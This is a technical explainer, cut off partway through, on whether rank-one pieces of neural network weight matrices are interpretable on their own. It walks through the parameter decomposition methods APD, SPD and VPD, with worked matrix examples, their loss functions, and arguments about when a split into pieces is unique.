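# Are Rank-One Components of Neural Network Weights Interpretable on Their Own?

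## What a rank-one piece of a weight matrix is

A neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Any such matrix can be rewritten as a sum of simpler matrices. The simplest nonzero ones have rank one, which means that each responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods from mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs internally), searches for a sum whose pieces match operations that the network has learned. Researchers do not yet know whether a single piece has a function that a person can understand by itself, or whether functions appear only when several pieces form a group.

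Whether rank-one pieces have functions on their own determines whether researchers should try to explain single pieces or groups of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into rank-one pieces and found that the model uses about 10,000 of them. If single pieces have functions, a person, or a language model working as an automatic labeller, can describe each one. If only groups have functions, many of those descriptions will be vague or wrong however good the labeller is, and researchers have to group the pieces first. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that an analysis that starts from wrong assumptions about a network's basic units is doomed.

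### Reading one direction and writing another

While it runs, a network holds its intermediate results as activation vectors, which are lists of numbers. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The outer product of two vectors U and V, written UVᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of U times the j-th number of V. Its effect on an input is easy to work out:

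(UVᵀ)x = U(Vᵀx)

The term Vᵀx is an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in V and x. It is a single number, zero when x is at right angles to V and negative when x points the opposite way. The output is U scaled by that number, so it always lies along U and depends on the input only through Vᵀx. Researchers call V the read direction and U the write direction as shorthand for this arithmetic.

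The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3) has rank two. It is the sum of a piece A, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and a piece B, with rows (0, 0) and (3, 3). For the input x = (3, −1), the calculation is as follows.

| Piece | Read direction V | Write direction U | Reading Vᵀx | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 3 | (6, 3) |
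| B | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 2 | (0, 6) |
| W = A + B | | | | (6, 9) |

For the input (1, −1), B's reading is zero, so deleting B would leave the output unchanged. Parameter decomposition relies on cases like this, because it is trained to find splits in which most pieces can be deleted on most inputs.

For the input (−3, 1), A's reading is −3 and its output is (−6, −3), the reverse of its earlier output. Because a rank-one piece responds to both positive and negative readings, it could do two different jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where certain pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. So being rank one does not guarantee that a piece has a single meaning.

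The arithmetic also doesn't determine which pieces to use. W is also the sum of C, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and D, with rows (0, 0) and (4, 3). D reads along (4, 3), a direction that neither A nor B reads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the general point that a weight matrix has many decompositions, and the weights alone do not specify which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses.

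Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the 10,000-piece decomposition, explains in its *Paper Summary* that it requires rank-one pieces because pieces should be simple enough to understand both in isolation and in combination. One of the larger matrices in that model measures 768 by 3,072 and holds about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840.

### The parts of a transformer

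Nearly all the evidence from language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind current AI assistants. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates are therefore not special, and a method for finding meaning in the stream has to look for directions.

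Each layer contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and an attention block. The MLP works on one token at a time. Its up matrix maps the residual stream to a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each of those numbers separately, and its down matrix maps the result back. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. The classic nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, neurons have a special status that coordinates of the residual stream lack. Barez, Wu and colleagues say the neurons form a privileged basis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

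An attention head moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns the vectors of the current and earlier tokens into keys. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The value matrix extracts information from each of those tokens, the head averages the results using the weights, and the output matrix writes the average into the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it moves.

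The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add together. Implementations usually stack the heads' matrices into one large matrix of each kind (query, key, value and output), so a rank-one piece of a stacked matrix can span several heads. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, six heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per MLP. Each layer has six matrices (the four attention matrices and the MLP's up and down matrices), for a total of 24.

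### Why neurons and heads looked like poor units

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the architecture itself, and for a while researchers tried to interpret them directly. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Heads have the same problem. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also handle acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons. It cites an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90% of them. Conversely, about a quarter of the attention units that the paper's own method learned were spread across several of the original heads.

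This is not true of every head. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, lists heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to adjacent tokens, following syntactic dependencies or focusing on rare words. But when a head serves several functions, experiments on it are hard to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that removing such a head shows that it is important but not what it does.

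The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks use overlapping directions to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is French") than they have dimensions. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store three features in it along directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU removes this interference by turning each −0.5 into zero. When two features occur together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if this is rare.

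With superposition, a matrix can have more natural pieces than its rank. The matrix that performs those three readings has two columns, so its rank is at most two, but its natural description has three rank-one pieces, one per feature. For this reason, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lets the number of pieces exceed the number of rows or columns in the matrix.

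It is uncertain how much of this happens in large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own, so polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition.

The case against neurons has also weakened somewhat. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement in an 8-billion-parameter model. With a better method for scoring each unit's influence, neurons did as well as the units of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to find interpretable directions. Neurons had looked worse partly because earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down matrix. Using the neurons themselves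 made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons at their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as the units of transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes trained to imitate an MLP layer. Over the broader range of their activations, however, neurons are polysemantic.

Treating neurons as units is one way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces. If we split an up matrix by rows, as C and D split W above, each piece feeds exactly one neuron. The argument over neurons is therefore partly about how to split the matrix, and the new results suggest that splitting by neuron is better than most researchers had assumed.

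### Subcomponents and components

In parameter decomposition, a subcomponent is one rank-one piece of one weight matrix. A component is a group of one or more subcomponents, possibly from several matrices and layers, that researchers treat as one unit. The 2025 method of Bushnaq and colleagues finds only subcomponents, so grouping them into larger components requires a further clustering step.

Some operations within a single matrix need more than one rank-one piece. For example, rotating a plane by 90 degrees turns the point (a, b) into (−b, a). One piece can read the first coordinate and write it into the second, while another reads the second coordinate and writes its negative into the first. Each piece alone flattens the plane onto a line, and only their sum is a rotation. Someone could label each piece correctly and still miss that the matrix rotates the plane.

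Other operations span more than one matrix. In an MLP, a piece of the up matrix may detect a pattern, but the down matrix produces the response. In attention, the score depends on a query and a key together, so a query piece affects attention only if its output direction overlaps with that of some key piece.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give an example that spans layers, although its parts are neurons and not subcomponents. In an 8-billion-parameter model, six neurons in six different layers promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. Removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Removing every other MLP neuron in the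 six layers, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts, gave 0.053. But removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so tests on one neuron at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

Given this background, it is surprising that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found that subcomponents were usually interpretable without being clustered into components. Their work includes an explicit method for this clustering, but they rarely used it because they rarely needed it. How much we can learn from this depends on what "interpretable" means.

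### Readable, separable, determined

The word "interpretable" covers at least three standards, and a rank-one piece can meet one while failing another. The field has no established terms for them, so this report sorts the evidence using the labels "readable", "separable" and "determined".

A piece is readable if a short description fits both the inputs on which it is active and what it writes. People often check only the inputs, by collecting the texts on which a piece is active and noticing that they have something in common. Cao and colleagues warn that a coherent set of texts does not establish that what the piece writes has the same meaning, and they test the write side separately. They find the feature of the matrix's output that the piece affects most, then have a language model judge whether the piece and the feature respond to similar things.

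A piece is separable if changing it alone has the effect its description predicts and few others. Someone who wants to edit a model needs separable pieces. Suppose one piece responds to the names of weekdays and pushes the output towards the word "morning", but three pieces in later layers do the same job and make up for any loss. The weekday piece is readable, because it is easy to label, but it isn't separable, because deleting it changes almost nothing.

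A piece is determined if every equally good decomposition contains it. If a piece is not determined, an accurate description of it may still reveal little about the network, because another analyst could have split the matrix differently and described other pieces just as accurately. A piece might also be determined but have inputs that fit no short description.

In this invented example, the first two standards hold but the third does not. A model stores each city's location as a point in a plane, and a rank-two operation copies that point from one part of the network to another. One analyst splits the operation into a north–south piece and an east–west piece. Both are easy to label, and deleting the north–south piece puts every city on the equator without changing its longitude. Another analyst splits the same operation along the diagonals, into a northeast piece and a southeast piece.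 The pieces of each split add up to the same matrix. Because cities lie in every direction, copying nearly any city's location takes both pieces under either split, so neither split is more economical. The north–south piece is readable and separable, but the only reason to prefer it to a diagonal piece is that maps are conventionally drawn with north–south and east–west axes.

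## How networks are decomposed into rank-one subcomponents

In the city example, neither split was more economical than the other, but parameter decomposition assumes that much of a network is different. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network contains many mechanisms and does not use all of them on every input. If they are right, some splits are more economical than others, and a training procedure can search for one in which each input needs only a few pieces.

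### From whole-network vectors to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), whose components can have any rank, not only rank one. APD joins all of a network's weights into one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length. Each component is therefore a full set of weights and can span several matrices and layers. APD trains the components to add up to the original weights. It also trains them so that only a few are used on any one input and each is simple, where lower-rank matrices count as simpler.

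APD estimates which components an input needs by using gradients to score how strongly each one affects the output. It keeps the k highest-scoring components and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. This works only if someone picks a suitable k in advance, and gradient estimates are often inaccurate. APD also needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the network. Braun and colleagues estimate that memory use scales, in the worst case, with roughly the square of the number of weights, and they applied the method only to toy networks.

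In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which replaced the whole-network vectors with rank-one pieces of single matrices. They did this mainly to save memory, since storing full matrices for every component is wasteful if most components have low rank and occupy few layers. The later decomposition of a language model covered 28 million weights and began with 38,912 pieces. Storing these as rank-one pieces takes about 121 million numbers, compared with about 1.1 trillion as whole-network vectors.

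Rank one therefore began as a computational choice rather than a finding about networks. There was some theoretical reason to expect low rank, since Braun and colleagues cite work on superposition suggesting that a network can hold many components without interference only if they have low rank or occupy few layers. But low rank could mean rank two or rank twenty. Braun and colleagues thought it might be possible to combine rank-one pieces where a mechanism had a higher rank. Bushnaq and colleagues also wrote that SPD does not depend on using rank-one pieces of single matrices, and suggested rank-one pieces that span every matrix in the network.

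SPD and its successor return rank-one subcomponents whatever the network contains, so their output is not evidence that the network's mechanisms have rank one. APD, by contrast, could return a component of rank 50 if the network contained one.

The 2025 experiments with SPD used toy networks. Christensen and Smith then adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model of induction, which is continuing a sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and repeating the token that followed it. In GPT-2 small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial Parameter Decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use) and applied it to all 24 matrices in the layers of their small language model. The rest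 of this section describes VPD step by step.

### Splitting each matrix

VPD represents each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

where C is the number of subcomponents and Δ (delta) is whatever they leave over. The original weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the vectors U and V. C can exceed the rank of the matrix, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition. Each MLP up matrix, whose rank is at most 768, started with 3,072 subcomponents. The query and key matrices got only 512 each, fewer than their 768 rows and columns, so Δ cannot vanish in any of them that has full rank.

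Including Δ makes the sum exact, but it also creates a loophole. Δ is an ordinary matrix that can have any rank, and if it did real work, the list of subcomponents would leave part of the network's computation out. VPD closes this loophole in two ways. It treats Δ as unneeded on every input, so the network has to work without it, and it adds a penalty that keeps its entries small:

L_Δ = (1/N) Σ Δᵢⱼ²

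The sum is over every entry of Δ for every matrix, and N is the total number of weights. This penalty also keeps the subcomponents from drifting away from the weights they are supposed to explain.

### Predicting which pieces an input needs

For each subcomponent at each token position, VPD predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent would not change the model's output. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. A subcomponent can respond strongly to the input, with a large Vᵀx, and still have an importance of 0, because later parts of the network may suppress its effect.

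Measuring importance directly would take far too many experiments, so both methods train neural networks to predict it. SPD used a tiny network for each subcomponent, with only that subcomponent's own reading as input. VPD uses a single transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text, including later ones. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

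Explaining a small network with the help of a much larger one may seem suspicious because, with sparse autoencoders, a powerful enough helper could extract a "feature" that the small network never represents in any usable form. Bushnaq and colleagues argued that this worry applies less to parameter decomposition. The helper only predicts which subcomponents can be removed, and the training procedure tests those predictions by removing subcomponents and checking the output. Still, any claim that an input uses a particular subcomponent rests on the prediction of a large network that nobody has interpreted.

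### Masks, with a worked example

The importance values do not multiply the pieces directly. Each one sets a minimum. For every piece and position, VPD picks a number r between 0 and 1 and calculates a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

The mask always lies between g and 1. VPD then runs the model with W replaced by

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_C U_C V_Cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

A piece with g = 1 keeps its full strength whatever r is, while a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and complete removal. For Δ, g is always 0, so its mask equals r.

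Suppose that a matrix has three subcomponents, A, B and C, that its Δ is zero, and that only one number in its output matters for a certain token. The calculation for two choices of r looks like this:

| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution at full strength | 5 | 3 | −3 | 5 |
| Importance g | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Random r | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Resulting mask | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
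| Masked contribution | 5 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 5.9 |
| Worst-case r | any | 1 | 0 | |
| Resulting mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Masked contribution | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

B's random mask, for example, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The random draw moves the output from 5 to 5.9, while the worst permitted choice moves it to 8. B and C cancel each other, so keeping one without the other distorts the output. A simpler test that cut every piece to its minimum at once would give 5.6. If B's importance were also 0, that test would give exactly 5 and miss the problem.

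Training can fix this by raising the importance of both B and C, so that the masks can no longer separate them, or by changing the vectors so that the cancelling pair disappears.

### Random and worst-case removal

VPD measures the damage from a set of masks with a reconstruction loss:

L_recon = average over texts x of D( f(x | W), f(x | W′) )

Here f(x | W) and f(x | W′) are the model's output probabilities on text x with the original and masked weights, and D is the KL divergence between them. The loss penalises importance values that are too low, because these allow masks that change the output. In principle the loss should cover every combination of r values, but there are infinitely many, so VPD uses two kinds of sample.

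In the stochastic version, which comes from SPD, each r is a random number between 0 and 1. One draw per training step is enough in practice. Each step masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, so training covers removals in single matrices as well as throughout the model.

The adversarial version, which is new in VPD, searches for r values that make the loss as high as possible. At each training step, an optimiser uses gradients to adjust these values three times, then carries them over to the next batch of texts. The subcomponents and the importance network are then trained to lower the loss under the resulting masks.

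Random masks test average behaviour, which a rare but disastrous combination hardly affects. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial loss, a search could still find masks for which the reconstruction was worse than random. In two otherwise identical runs, adding the adversarial loss helped most when r was small, that is, when the unneeded pieces were almost completely removed. In a post announcing the work, they argue that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour, since these usually test random removals or a single large one. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it rests mainly on their experience with one small language model.

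VPD also keeps the random masks, which stop training from stalling early on and from focusing on the worst case at the expense of typical ones.

### The two penalties on importance

The reconstruction losses have a trivial solution, which is to give every piece an importance of 1 so that nothing is ever removable. The importance penalty rules this out. For each subcomponent c, let s_c be the sum of g^p over the n token positions in a batch. Then

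L_importance = (1/n) Σ s_c

with the sum running over all subcomponents. The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 costs only 0.01, which makes the early optimisation easier. At p = 0.4 it costs about 0.4, and the penalty is closer to a plain count of the pieces that each token needs.

This penalty gives no reason to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs on different inputs. Splitting it leaves the total number of uses the same. Since being rank one does not rule out such double duty, VPD adds a penalty on frequent use:

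L_frequency = (1/n) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

Suppose one piece has an importance of 1 at 1,000 positions. Before the division by n, it adds 1,000 to the importance penalty and about 9,970 to the frequency penalty. If two pieces cover 500 of those positions each, together they still add 1,000 to the importance penalty, but only about 8,970 to the frequency penalty. The reconstruction losses limit this splitting, because each new piece has to be removable while the other is in use. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm partly by arguing that a frequently used piece needs more precise numbers, and so a longer description. They also say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one.

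With the settings for the language model, the complete loss is

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_Δ

How finely VPD divides a network depends partly on the weights the analyst gives the two penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the importance weight as among the settings that need the most tuning. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, each token needs too many pieces. A frequency weight that is too low tends to produce fewer, overly polysemantic pieces.

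The penalties also do little to separate mechanisms that are always in use. In the discussion below their post, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. VPD can still find a mechanism that nearly every token uses. As an example, they cite a pair of pieces that makes the model attend to the previous token.

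### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unneeded pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same is not a sufficient test, though it would take much less compute. Bushnaq and colleagues show this by constructing a decomposition that passes the test but explains nothing.

One can invent a separate component θ_x for every datapoint x in the training set, with weights chosen so that a network containing only θ_x gives the same output on x as the original network. Each θ_x has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on everything else. A final component equals the original weights minus the sum of all the invented ones, and has an importance of 0 everywhere.

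The components form a lookup table of the training data, even though they add up exactly to the original weights. Each input needs only one component, the fewest possible, and removing all the others leaves the output unchanged. Someone could build this table without looking inside the original network, and it would be useless on new inputs.

The lookup table works when every component is present and when only the needed one is, but not for most combinations in between. For two datapoints x and y, the importance values on x permit a network that contains both θ_x and θ_y, since unneeded components may stay. But θ_y consists of invented weights unrelated to x, and adding them to θ_x will generally ruin the output. Requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination therefore rules out the lookup table.

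The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose one set of pieces explains how the model closes a bracket and another explains how it chooses a pronoun. If unneeded pieces are harmless, a network that contains both sets will still handle both inputs correctly. Researchers could, in principle, build an account of the whole model from accounts of single inputs. In the lookup table, the explanation of each input would hold only as long as the pieces for all other inputs were absent.

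Training rewards subcomponents that can be kept or removed without harm on inputs that do not need them, which is part of what makes them separable. It does not require that removing a subcomponent where it is needed have a simple, predictable effect. No term in the loss measures how easy subcomponents are to describe, so if they turn out to be easy to describe, that is a finding, because the training did not directly optimize for it.

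If two pieces cancel, as B and C do in the table, both have to count as important. If either of two pieces is enough on its own, the rule requires only one of them to count, and the importance penalty favours marking only one. Which one gets marked may be arbitrary, and deleting it alone would change nothing, even if its importance is 1. Bushnaq and colleagues made a related point about networks that repair themselves, where a subcomponent can be causally important for an output that would survive its removal.

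### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues themselves say that the requirement may be too strict if taken literally. In theoretical models of superposition, a layer can hold more circuits than it has neurons, although only a few are in use at a time. Each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output, but most of this noise cancels because it is unrelated from one circuit to another. A worst-case search can undo the cancellation by removing only the circuits whose noise is negative.

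Suppose that the circuits in use contribute 5 to the output, while 100 idle circuits contribute noise, 50 of them +0.1 each and 50 of them −0.1 each. When no circuits are masked, the noise adds up to zero. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but the worst masks shift it by 5, which can double it. Training that required the output to stay the same under every mask would have to treat all 100 idle circuits as important, and would no longer give a short description of what the network is doing.

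The authors respond first by restricting the search. They want it to expose systematic faults, where the same masks do damage on many inputs, rather than exploit noise on a single input. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they use the same r values for every text in a batch. During training, each slot in the batch has its own r values, but these persist while the texts change, which makes them harder to tune to any one text.

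Second, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals someone would actually want to perform. A person who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the pieces that matter only in biological contexts. That set is very unlikely to match the noise pattern of some unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave on that text and few others. In their view, a description that ignores the idle circuits is mostly but not completely faithful, and the gain in brevity is usually worth the loss in faithfulness. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

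Their language model decomposition is far from completely robust. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A long enough search can therefore severely degrade the output by changing only pieces that VPD considers unneeded. Some of this may be the harmless kind of fragility, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable. The practical reply is convincing for someone who plans a few specific edits. It is less convincing for the larger aim of combining many local explanations into an account of the whole model, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for that.

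Using rank-one pieces makes the test even stricter. The 90-degree rotation, for example, takes two pieces. On an input that does not need the rotation, it might be safe to keep both pieces or remove both, but not to keep one without the other. VPD tests the pieces separately, so it could mark both as important. If it treated them as a single rank-two component, it would only test them together. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this difference and do not know whether it causes serious problems in practice. One possible solution is to group the pieces during training instead of afterwards.

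Cao and colleagues left these losses out of their own method. When they tested the removal losses and the penalty on Δ, they found mixed effects on VPD and mostly harmful effects on a transcoder-based alternative. Their method instead trains the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers. They also report that VPD did poorly on larger models. In their test, a language model was given four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and had to identify the fifth. Guessing would score 0.20, and VPD's pieces scored 0.20 on a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.22 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

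These results cast doubt on whether VPD scales in its current form, although the comparison covers only one matrix in each model. They are weaker evidence against the removal losses, which are meant to make unneeded pieces harmless in every combination. The odd-one-out test doesn't measure this, but whether the texts that activate a piece have something in common. Without the penalty on Δ, the pieces also don't have to add up to the original matrix, so even a readable set may leave out part of what the matrix does.

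## Mathematical arguments: when a rank-one piece is determined and when it is arbitrary

The city example split one matrix in two equally good ways. Algebra shows how common this is and what conditions make a split unique.

### One matrix, many splits

A rank-one matrix UVᵀ determines the vectors U and V up to scaling. Their individual lengths are arbitrary, because doubling V and halving U gives the same matrix.

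From rank two upwards, the pieces themselves can change. Put the write directions of r pieces side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and their read directions as the columns of a matrix V. The sum of the pieces is then UVᵀ. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

UVᵀ = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ)

because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The columns of UM are new write directions, and the rows of M⁻¹Vᵀ are the read directions that go with them. The new pieces add up to exactly the old matrix. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes this as a limitation of writing any weight matrix as a product of two factors.

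A diagonal M only rescales the vectors, and a permutation only reorders the pieces, so neither changes the set of pieces. Apart from the rescalings, an analyst can choose r² − r numbers freely. For a 768 by 768 matrix of full rank, that is 589,056 numbers, almost as many as the matrix's 589,824 entries.

The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every point of a plane unchanged, has rank two. Here are three ways to split it:

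| Split | Columns of M | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the axes | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.866) | rows (0.75, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.25) | rows (0.25, −0.433) and (−0.433, 0.75) |
| Slanted | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) |

In the rotated split, the diagonal entries add up to 1 and the values of 0.433 cancel. Any other angle would also work. In the slanted split, each piece reads along one direction and writes along another. The first, for example, reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 0).

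### What can single out a split

One way to remove the ambiguity is to use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which requires the read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the write directions too. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* recommends it for this purpose. Each piece then has a strength, called its singular value, and when these values all differ, only one split meets the requirement. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) can be split into pieces that read and write along the axes, which are perpendicular. If the pieces instead read along the axes rotated by 30 degrees, they have to write along (1.73, 0.5) and (−1, 0.87), which are not perpendicular.

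The 2×2 identity matrix has two equal singular values, so any two perpendicular directions give a valid SVD split into rank-one pieces. When singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the pieces substantially. For example, the SVD splits the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) along the axes, but changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates the pieces by about 32 degrees.

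Even a unique SVD may not match anything the network has learned, since the network's mechanisms need not be orthogonal. The SVD also cannot return more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and it does not depend on the inputs the network receives. Bushnaq and colleagues liken VPD to an SVD without these restrictions, which allows extra pieces and chooses them by their effects on the rest of the network.

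The other remedy is to use the inputs to choose the split. Suppose the identity matrix receives only multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and later layers need its exact output. Each input then needs only one piece of the axis split but both pieces of the rotated split. For example, the rotated pieces map (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.433) and (0.25, −0.433), so removing either makes the output wrong.

No other split needs as few pieces per input as the axis split. If a piece is not needed for the input (1, 0), its read direction must be perpendicular to (1, 0), and the same goes for (0, 1). This fixes both read directions, and the matrix's outputs then fix the write directions.

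If the inputs are instead multiples of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same reasoning gives the slanted split, which no rule requiring right angles would find. Its first piece acts on the inputs along (1, 0), but its read direction is (1, −1), because the piece must give zero on (1, 1). A read direction alone can therefore mislead about which inputs a piece acts on.

When three equally common kinds of input lie 120 degrees apart in the plane, three different splits are equally good. Each split has two pieces, and two kinds of input need one piece each while the third needs both. This takes an average of 4/3 pieces per input, which is the minimum, regardless of which kind needs both. If one kind becomes rarer, the best split is the one in which that kind needs both pieces. A change in the data can thus change which pieces are determined, even though the weights stay the same.

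Adding a third piece does not help. Three pieces along the three directions, each scaled by 2/3, add up to the identity, but on an input along the first direction, the first piece supplies only two thirds of the output. The other two supply the rest, so none of the three can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made this point about linear maps in general. A transcoder can keep splitting such a map into narrower latents, but subcomponents must add up to the original weights, so extra ones bring no gain.

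A nonlinearity can make the extra pieces worthwhile. If a ReLU follows the three readings in the earlier superposition example, it sets the interference from the two idle pieces to zero. Those pieces can then be removed, and each feature can have its own piece.

A nonlinearity between reading and writing would almost completely determine the rank-one pieces. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) puts one inside low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix. With a ReLU and a rule that keeps only the largest readings, the pieces can only be reordered and rescaled without changing what the adapter computes. Ordinary subcomponents have no nonlinearity there, so determining them depends on the inputs and the later layers.

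### Pieces that always work together

The argument from inputs works only if some inputs don't require all of the pieces. Suppose instead that r pieces form a group, and any input that requires one of them requires them all. On those inputs, every mask in the group equals 1, so the network uses only the sum of the pieces.

Mixing the pieces with some M doesn't change their sum, the number of pieces in use or how often each is used. On inputs where every reading in the group was zero, the new readings are also zero, because they are mixtures of the old ones. The reconstruction losses, the two penalties on importance and the penalty on Δ all stay the same. The training objective therefore doesn't favor one version over another, and the pieces that training returns depend on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values. Bushnaq and colleagues found a group of this kind in a toy network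 in 2025 and noted that its pieces "need not align with any particular basis".

Real data will rarely be this even. If most of a model's cities lay close to the equator, it could often drop the north–south piece with little effect, which would favour splitting along the map's axes. But noise in training might outweigh this preference, so in practice a piece can be more or less determined.

Mixing does not change the group as a whole. The new read directions span the same space as the old ones, and the same is true of the write directions. An analyst can therefore be confident about what a group reads, what it writes and how it transforms one into the other, but the axes inside the group are not determined. For example, a 90-degree rotation that the network always uses whole is one mechanism of rank two. It can be split into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and none is more informative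 about the network than the others.

### Several mechanisms in one piece

The opposite problem also occurs. Rank-one matrices that share a read direction add up to another rank-one matrix:

U₁Vᵀ + U₂Vᵀ = (U₁ + U₂)Vᵀ

The same is true if they share a write direction. Two mechanisms can therefore merge into one piece without raising its rank.

Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, designed a network that makes such merging easy to see. It stores many small circuits and runs exactly one at a time. In a version with 64 circuits, each circuit handles a single number, and the network has eight memory slots for storing that number. A pair of slots (i, j) identifies each circuit, giving 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, and extra neurons carry this label from layer to layer.

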